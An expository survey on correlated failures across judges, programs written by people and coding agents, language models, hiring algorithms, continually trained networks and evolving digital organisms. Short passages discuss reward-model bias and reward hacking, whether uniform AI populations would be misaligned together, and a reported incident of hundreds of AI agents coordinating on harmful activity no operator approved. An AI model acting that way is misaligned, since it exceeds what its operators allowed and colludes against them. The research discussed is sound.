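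In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied judges that wrongly reject correct answers. They trained two models with seven to eight billion weights to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At the default threshold, a judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

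The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model answered correctly during training. One strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. The Llama model trained with this judge then said "I don't know" to 98% of the questions outside the training set about former-state capitals it had known. It hadn't forgotten them, since it answered 94% of these questions correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". In another experiment, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%.

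A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two trained models stopped giving 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The models learned a bias that the judges shared and that voting therefore preserved. This is not reward hacking in the usual sense, because the models didn't find a trick.

### What disagreement can detect

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive how much of the judges' error disagreement can reveal. Suppose M judges use comparable scales, their errors have variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation r. The error of their mean score then has the same variance as any average of correlated errors, r·s² + (1−r)·s²/M. The expected variance among their scores, which measures their disagreement, has a similar formula:

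Expected disagreement = (1−r)·s²·(M−1)/M

The two variances add up to s², so for a given s², more of the error remains after averaging when the judges disagree less. The table shows this for five judges with s² = 1. It also shows how much the mean score overrates the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses if errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation r | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error | Average overrating |
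|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.1 points |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.5 points |

Low disagreement could also mean that the judges are accurate, because nobody knows s² in advance. If five judges all give a response 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 with all five overrating it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two.

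Adding more reward models of the same kind doesn't solve reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the result of optimal training against it approaches the result of optimal training against the average reward of all possible members. The difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. If that average reward is biased, a larger ensemble brings the language model closer to what the biased reward favors.

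Detecting a shared error requires outside information or a further assumption about the errors. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answers to only 1% of the training problems, the late collapse in accuracy largely disappeared. A stronger judge is a less reliable outside check, because Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in its scores look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside checks can remove this distortion if their errors are independent, which is more plausible for a program that verifies answers and a separate judge than for two closely related language models.

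## How often different language models fail together

An outside check helps only if it fails on different cases from the system it checks. Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. N teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

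### Programs written by people

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

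The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If program i fails at rate p_i and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is

P(two or more fail) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i) − Σ p_i · Π_{j≠i}(1 − p_j)

The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the formula predicts about 127 shared failures in the million tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

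Students at different universities failed on the same inputs, so shared teaching can't be the whole explanation. Many of the shared mistakes were subtle errors in mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers in borderline cases when arithmetic has limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification was at fault, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

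Avizienis and some former students objected that better development methods would have kept the failures independent. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had used methods close to those the critics recommended, and had also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

As with Jordan's retrained networks, some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written independently can fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. For two programs written with no contact at all,

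P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is one that half of all programmers would get wrong, and that nobody would get the others wrong. A program then fails on one input in 2,000 on average. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on one input in four million. Instead, they both fail on one in 4,000, which is a thousand times as often.

### Programs written by coding agents

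Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification. They used 23 models in five coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and asked each model to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests, and 27 of these also passed a million further tests. But the other 21 often failed on the same tests.

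| Programs | Number | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson's students | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, all languages | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python only | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust only | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal only | 13 | 3 | 419 |

One mistake caused most of the overlap. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be very large even though a small one would contain them. The number of matching pairs that Ron and colleagues report implies that 16 of the 21 failing programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Four of the 16 were written in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust.

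Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took majority votes. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for 218 of the original 387. Voting reduced failures from the circle mistake much less. A random program has a one in three chance of being among the 16 that made it, and a random group of three has a 25% chance of containing at least two of them.

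In a study with only one specification, a single tricky piece of geometry can dominate the result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests. If failures were independent, two remaining solutions that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests would share F₁ · F₂ / T failures on average. For example, solutions that fail six and five of 30 tests would share one. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this, rising to 72% on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows.

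A single solution passed every test 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote among three solutions and 91% for a vote among five. Voting among five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 24% when all five solutions came from the same model. Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

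Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions and found that failures on different inputs often had the same cause. In one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Two programs can therefore look diverse on a small set of tests and still share a fault.

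### Redundancy without independence

Hatton replied to Knight and Leveson in 1997 that several ordinary versions of a program could still be a better investment than one excellent version, even if they sometimes fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, examined this argument using Knight and Leveson's data. The average failure rate was 0.070% for a single program and 0.0037% for a majority of three, 19 times lower. The published failure counts imply that if failures had been independent, the majority's rate would have been about 640 times lower than a single program's. Correlation removed most of the theoretical benefit but still left a large improvement.

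Littlewood and colleagues found that voting doesn't always reduce failures by a larger factor as the programs get better, although Hatton had expected it to. In data from the NASA programs, which ran under six sets of conditions, voting reduced the failure rate by factors of 2 to 64, and the smallest reduction came in the conditions where single programs failed least. A developer therefore can't assume that voting will remain worthwhile as the programs improve.

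Cheap coding agents remove Hatton's main obstacle, the cost of extra versions, but they also make it easy to compare a vote with the best available model. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the strongest model, GPT-OSS, passed every test 98% of the time by itself, while the best mixed pair of models did so 97% of the time. In Ron and colleagues' million tests, none of Codex's programs failed, so no vote could have improved on them. Voting is most useful to a developer who doesn't know which model is best for the task.

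### Agreement on wrong answers

When models answer questions instead of writing programs, researchers can check both whether they fail on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice results for over 350 models on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
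|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In some pairs, the two models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87% of such questions.

Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 80% of mistaken models choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two, two unrelated models will agree on 66% of their shared errors (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). The 60% agreement on HELM therefore doesn't show that the models reason alike, but it still matters for voting, because a majority can be wrong together whatever the cause.

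Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate models. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but they measured whether two programs fail the same test, whatever the programs output. Both findings can hold, because stronger models could fail together less often and still give the same wrong answer more often when they do.

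Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity called CAPA that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly. If they are otherwise unrelated and choose wrong answers at random, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, a simple chance-corrected score is

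(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42

CAPA uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, with 0 for chance agreement. It also accounts for the probability that each model gives to every option, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues, too, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

When language models make the same mistakes, using one to judge another can inflate the other's score. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model as the judge and graded the others against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same error. The effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

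Language models' errors are also correlated when they make forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed it. At that correlation, if the models' errors have equal variance, averaging the three forecasts leaves about 85% of the variance of one model's errors (0.77 + 0.23/3).

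Unrelated forecasters can also have highly correlated errors on this measure, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose half the answers are "yes" and two people independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shared outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each person's error, and their own random picks add 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

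### Shared origins and flawed questions

In a regression on Hugging Face leaderboard data, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture, with the other factors held fixed. More accurate models still agreed more often on wrong answers after these adjustments. But a company's models usually share both training data and methods, so the regression can't show which of these makes them alike. Distillation may also pass one model's weaknesses to another.

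Spiro lists overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but doesn't separate their effects. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' average errors in five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text, but five subject areas are too few to make this more than a possibility.

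Flawed questions can also create apparent agreement. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong in the same way. Suppose three questions in a hundred have incorrect keys. These questions matter little when two models each miss 30 others, but they account for almost all the recorded errors of two nearly perfect models, which give the same answer to each of the three. This could partly explain why accurate models seem to err alike, and adjusting for company and architecture doesn't remove the effect.

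The programming experiments partly avoid this problem. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems with precise specifications and checked their tests against solutions written by people. Failures were still correlated, so unclear questions can't be the only cause. The researchers argue that memorisation is also an unlikely cause, because memorised solutions would usually be correct and so would not enter the comparison of failures. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, an ambiguous rule about comparing angles did cause some failures, but the circle mistake was an error in geometry.

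Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in pairs and controlled for wrong answers that many models choose. For each pair and question, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers match. A wrong option that most models choose, or an incorrect answer key, raises this baseline, so the resulting matches don't count as a special similarity between the two models. The method can show that some pairs are more alike than others, but not why models in general share so many errors.

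### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture arises when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can reduce overall welfare even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces and each decision-maker is right to prefer it.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first, and the other chooses from the remaining two. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. Different evaluators make independent errors. An algorithm ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 16% and third 24%, but gives both firms the same ranking.

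If both firms use human evaluators, the firm that chooses first hires the good candidate half the time. When it doesn't, the other firm hires the good candidate if its evaluator ranks them first (50%) or second behind the person already hired (12.5%). The good candidate therefore gets a job with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 81%. If both firms use the algorithm, the good candidate gets a job only if the algorithm ranks them in its top two, which happens 76% of the time.

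| Firms' choices | Each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use people | 40.6% | 81% |
| One uses the algorithm | 47% with the algorithm, 37.5% without | 84.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 38% | 76% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. It gains by switching first (47% instead of 40.6%), and if its rival has already switched, it gains slightly by following (38% instead of 37.5%). But once both have switched, both are worse off than when they used people, because the firm that chooses second no longer gets a second opinion.

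Monoculture can also shut some applicants out entirely. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that ranked real résumés for the same job and interviewed their top quarter. With 20 independent random rankings, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Accurate rankings would also agree about weak applicants, so some of those 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, and the difference can't all be counted as harm.

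The overall effect of monoculture depends on the market. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more firms to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the welfare loss in its model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither argument rules out serious harm to applicants whom every firm rejects.

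### Uniform populations of AI systems

Hubinger (2020) argues in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that if most advanced AI systems are copies of one model or products of similar training, they will probably all be aligned to about the same degree. The alignment of the first advanced system would then matter a great deal, because later ones are likely to turn out the same way.

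Similarity among systems could be good or bad. If developers align the first system, the same methods will probably work for its successors. If they fail, the successors will probably be misaligned too, and there may be no trustworthy systems to help detect or contain them. Suppose there are ten systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is misaligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but some of the others are almost certainly aligned. If the ten are either all aligned or all misaligned, there is a 90% chance that none is misaligned and a 10% chance that all are. Similarity is safer if a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, and diversity is safer if the aligned systems could stop it.

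Readers of Hubinger's essay questioned how uniform the systems would be. Someone might fine-tune an aligned model into a misaligned one, or similar training methods might produce different models if path dependence is high. Correlated exam mistakes don't resolve this question, because two models can share a misconception about geometry and have different goals. The earlier finding by Chang, Kuo and colleagues is more relevant. They found that safety-trained models tend to fail on the same inputs, even when the models have different pretraining runs and data recipes.

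Tieman and Markou also point to a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few refused. But agents that coordinate can influence each other, so the incident doesn't show how much of this uniformity came from shared training.

### Predicting and reducing shared failure

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how to prevent several models from all failing on the same person when only one dataset is available. Retraining with different seeds helps if the errors come from the seed. For example, if each run independently has a 30% chance of failing on an input, five runs all fail on it with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

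Retraining with a new seed doesn't fix an error caused by missing data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group whose members repay their loans. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants contains nobody from this group with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Every model trained on such a sample may then reject the whole group. With 3,000 past applicants, the probability falls to 5%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the probability of a joint failure to γ grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

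A developer who has to choose among finished models needs a way to predict which will fail together. Tieman and Markou estimate this from the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers compress to 500 and 600 bytes separately and to 800 bytes together, their distance is (800 − 500)/600, or 0.5. Answers that share more structure compress better together, so their distance is smaller. Tieman and Markou then shuffle the bytes in each answer and subtract the distance expected from the shuffled versions. The remainder reflects how the two models arrange their text, not the length of their answers or the characters they use.

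Pairs with a larger remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks that Tieman and Markou tried. The average correlation was −0.22 after they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and −0.11 when they used one of the better measures of meaning. This weak relationship was enough to improve voting a little. Of all 501,942 possible groups of five models, they selected the 200 most diverse by this measure. Majority votes in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 in groups of similar accuracy. The method requires no answer key, so a developer could use it before knowing which questions the models will face. Tieman and Markou think the benefit was small partly because the 38 models offered little diversity, even though they came from 20 providers.

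## Re-randomising units in networks that keep learning

A single network also contains a kind of diversity, because random starting weights let its units respond to different features of the input. A network that trains on one task after another may gradually lose this diversity and become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This can happen even if the network still performs perfectly on its old tasks, so it is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks makes a network worse at old ones.

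Developers usually avoid both problems by freezing a network's weights after training. When enough new data have accumulated, they train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, each retraining can cost millions of dollars.

### Two thousand tasks in a row

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) turned ImageNet into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two classes of photograph apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 600 images of each class for 250 passes, then classified 100 new images of each. The network then moved on to two other classes, keeping all its weights except those in the output layer, which were reset. Because the researchers paired the classes at random, later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

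Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden units and can only add up weighted inputs. Accuracy ended below the linear network's with the largest step size that worked well at first. With smaller steps, it rose over the first few tasks before it declined.

The journal version, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), adds an experiment with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time. Since the problem gets harder as classes accumulate, Dohare and colleagues compared this network with others trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network did better up to about 40 classes, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Earlier learning can therefore help for a while, and a short series of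 tasks may show no loss of plasticity.

### What changes inside the network

The weights are the only part of the learner that differs between the first task and the 2,000th. Dohare and colleagues infer that random starting weights have some useful property that training removes. They looked for it in a simpler series of 800 tasks, each scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way, and found three changes.

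Some units stopped working. The networks used rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the input to the unit, w its incoming weights and b a constant that it also learns. If w·x + b is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. A small change in w leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero too and the unit is "dead". At one step size, up to 25% of the units had died after 800 tasks.

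The weights also grew. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. Steps must then be small enough for the steepest directions, which slows progress in the others.

Finally, the units' outputs became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer's outputs. If pattern k accounts for a share p_k of the total,

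effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k · ln p_k)

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has a 97% share and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A few patterns may be enough for the current task but still be a poor basis for learning the next one.

Small random weights avoid all three problems because they make units that differ from each other and respond to at least some inputs. Gradient descent only lowers the loss on the current task, so nothing makes it preserve variety that a later task might need. It also can't revive a dead unit, which receives no gradient, or separate units that have become identical.

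This explanation is incomplete, because dropout made the loss of plasticity worse even though the number of dead units, the size of the weights and the effective rank stayed about the same as in ordinary training.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard method for computing a network's gradients. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which also replaces a few units during training. After each gradient step, the program does the following in every hidden layer:

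1. It updates each unit's usefulness score, u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w_out|, where h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 has a current contribution of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A dead unit contributes nothing, so its score halves about every 69 steps.
2. It excludes new units from replacement until they reach a minimum age, which was 100 steps for the ImageNet tasks and 1,000 for CIFAR-100. Otherwise it would replace them at once, because they start with a score of zero.
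3. It multiplies the number of older units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total. For CIFAR-100, the rate was 10⁻⁵ and the last hidden layer had 512 units, so the total grew by about 0.005 per step and reached one after about 200 steps.
4. When the total passes one, it replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit gets random incoming weights from the original starting distribution, and its outgoing weights, score and age are all zero.

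Because the new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, the unit doesn't change the network's output at first. If the unit is active, gradient descent can adjust its outgoing weights, and once these are no longer zero, its incoming weights begin to change too.

With continual backpropagation, networks showed no loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and did better on the ImageNet tasks than with any other method tested. Restarting the whole network for every ImageNet task would have given nearly the same final accuracy. But by the 5,000th task, a restarted network needed about 125 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, while one trained with continual backpropagation needed about ten.

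Dohare and colleagues compare their method to evolution because it combines variation with selection. But new units inherit nothing from successful ones, unlike the copies a program makes when it selects among whole models. Selection only determines which units are discarded, and gradient descent trains their replacements.

### Robots that forget how to walk

In reinforcement learning, the data change whenever the learner's behaviour changes, even if its surroundings stay the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. Every two million time steps, they changed the friction between the robot's feet and the floor. Ordinary PPO did well until the first change, then got steadily worse. Better settings for its optimiser slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

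PPO also failed when the friction never changed. Performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Similar experiments usually stop at about three million steps, so they would miss the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to the robot forgetting how to walk and then being unable to relearn. With continual backpropagation and a little weight decay, performance kept improving for all 50 million steps. When continual backpropagation was used without weight decay, results depended heavily on the settings.

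Replacing units doesn't help if forgetting is the main problem. On a set of simulated robot tasks in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally did no better than the algorithm it was added to. The method uses only current data to score how useful each unit is, so it may even discard units that an old task needs.

### Does lasting learning need randomness?

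In experiments by Dohare and colleagues, weight decay alone, which adds no randomness, let a network keep improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It also largely preserved plasticity in the ant robot when the friction changed. These results count against the paper's conclusion that sustained deep learning "requires a random, non-gradient component".

Weight decay was less successful on the scrambled digits, where units kept dying. This may be because shrinking a dead unit's weights brings a negative sum closer to zero but doesn't make it positive. Shrink and Perturb also shrinks every weight, but then adds a small random change, which can bring a dead unit back. It almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on the digits, though too much noise made that loss of plasticity worse. On the ant robot, it was not much better than weight decay alone.

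Randomness is clearly not sufficient. Dropout is random and was harmful, and the networks that lost plasticity had gradient noise throughout their training.

The conclusion combines two claims: that learning needs something besides the gradient of the current task, and that this must be random. Dead units support the first claim. So does *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, which uses a mathematical analysis of a single ReLU to argue that resets are necessary when an adversary chooses what the unit must learn. But a reset need not use new random weights. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), rescaling an inactive unit's existing incoming weights worked about as well as drawing new ones. *FIRE* (2026) instead calculates the reset by looking for the weights closest to the current ones that make each layer preserve the lengths of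 its inputs. It did better than standard resets on image, language and reinforcement-learning tasks.

Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, use no resets at all. Their optimiser, AdamO, adds a penalty for each layer's weight matrix W:

penalty = ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, and for layers with fewer outputs than inputs the penalty uses WWᵀ instead. In a square layer, the penalty is zero when the units' incoming weight vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other. Such a layer doesn't stretch or shrink its input in any direction, so no direction becomes much harder to learn than the others.

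The penalty can also revive dead units, because it acts on their weights directly. Suppose two units receive the same two inputs, which are never negative. One unit is active, with weights (0.6, 0.8). The other has weights (−0.8, −0.6), so its sum is never positive and it is dead. The task gives the dead unit no gradient, but the penalty pushes its weights towards a right angle with the active unit's. If the active unit's weights stay fixed, the dead unit's weights end up at (−0.8, 0.6), and it responds whenever the second input is more than a third larger than the first. Rosseau and colleagues note that revival isn't guaranteed. Their experiments included series of up to 1,000 image tasks and 20 rounds of four simplified Atari games. Their methods matched or beat the alternatives they tested, including one that resets inactive units.

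Leaky ReLUs can prevent many of these deaths. They multiply negative inputs by a fixed fraction instead of replacing them with zero, so they always pass on some gradient. Dohare and colleagues found that leaky ReLUs still lost plasticity in a small test problem. However, Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, found that multipliers between about 0.6 and 0.9 worked best. They tested several kinds of unit on the two-class ImageNet tasks and on CIFAR 5+1, which alternates between tasks with five classes and tasks with one. The table gives average accuracy during training.

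| Type of unit | Two-class ImageNet tasks | CIFAR 5+1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| Leaky ReLU | 85.3% | 48.9% |
| Smooth version of leaky ReLU | 85.4% | 49.9% |
| Smooth version with a random multiplier | 86.2% | 57.0% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the unit, with no added randomness. Part of this gain may be due to tuning, since Lillo and Cheney tried 64 settings for the leaky ReLU and only two for the ordinary one. Drawing the multiplier at random during training improved the results further, especially on CIFAR 5+1.

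All these methods still start from random weights, and one of them, L2 Init, pulls each weight back towards its own starting value instead of towards zero. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), L2 Init preserved plasticity better than ordinary weight decay. The initial random draw may therefore provide enough variety for a long series of tasks, as long as training doesn't destroy it.

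### Language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether language models lose plasticity on ordinary text. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the vocabulary embeddings. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with fresh samples. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell and discarded the copy.

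All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but the effect was small. The two smallest began to get worse after the first cycle, while the 83-million-weight model improved until the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that for a model with P weights, the decline begins after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

blocks of five billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the fitted formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, although this is well beyond the sizes they tested.

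Three smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so the loss doesn't require abrupt changes of task. Inactive units, the explanation from image networks, fitted these results poorly. They became more common in some models, but not in the later training of the 12-million-weight model, which was among the worst affected. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest resets and stronger weight decay as possible remedies but did not test them.

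Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, did test stronger weight decay, in models with up to four billion weights. They varied its strength during pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. The usual strength is 0.1, but the best results after fine-tuning came from 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and from 0.3 for one pretrained on 140 tokens per weight. The model pretrained at 0.3 had a higher pretraining loss than one trained at the usual strength, yet it learned the new tasks better. Stronger weight decay improved plasticity without any added noise, but each model went through only one round of fine-tuning, whereas the ImageNet experiments used thousands of tasks.

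## Selecting among randomly perturbed copies of a model

While continual backpropagation varies the units inside one network, evolutionary search makes altered copies of the whole network, scores them and builds the next generation from those that score well. In living things, when mutations are common, selection can favour the organisms that tolerate them best over those that reproduce fastest. Selection among perturbed networks might also produce robust ones.

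### Survival of the flattest

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) calculates a genome's effective fitness by multiplying the number of copies it makes by the fraction of those copies that still work. Suppose a fast genome makes ten copies and a slow one makes six. At a low mutation rate, 95% of the fast genome's copies work and 99% of the slow one's, so they leave 9.5 and 5.9 working copies. At a high mutation rate, the percentages might fall to 40% and 80%. The fast genome then leaves 4 working copies and the slow one 4.8, so the slow one takes over.

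Biologists picture this as a landscape in which each point is a genome and its height is that genome's rate of reproduction. The fast genome sits on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations sharply reduce that rate, while the slow one sits on a lower, broader peak. Selection favours the group of related genomes with the highest average rate, and at high mutation rates that can be the group on the broad peak, an effect called "survival of the flattest".

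Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, demonstrated the effect with digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. From each of 40 ancestors, they evolved two populations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of these pairs, the program that evolved at the lower mutation rate copied itself faster, and they had it compete against the slower one at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough.

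Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, reran the competitions and confirmed the effect. But the mutation rate at which the slower program began to win depended on the random priorities that the software gave the programs at the start. The original experiments used one fixed set of priorities for each pair, and the switch came at an average of about 1.4 mutations per genome per copy. With new priorities for every competition, the average rose to about 2.0. One pair showed no clear pattern, and another switched at 0.5 instead of about 3.5. Comas and colleagues doubted that the result extends to RNA viruses, because even these unusually fast-mutating viruses usually have only about one mutation per genome or fewer.

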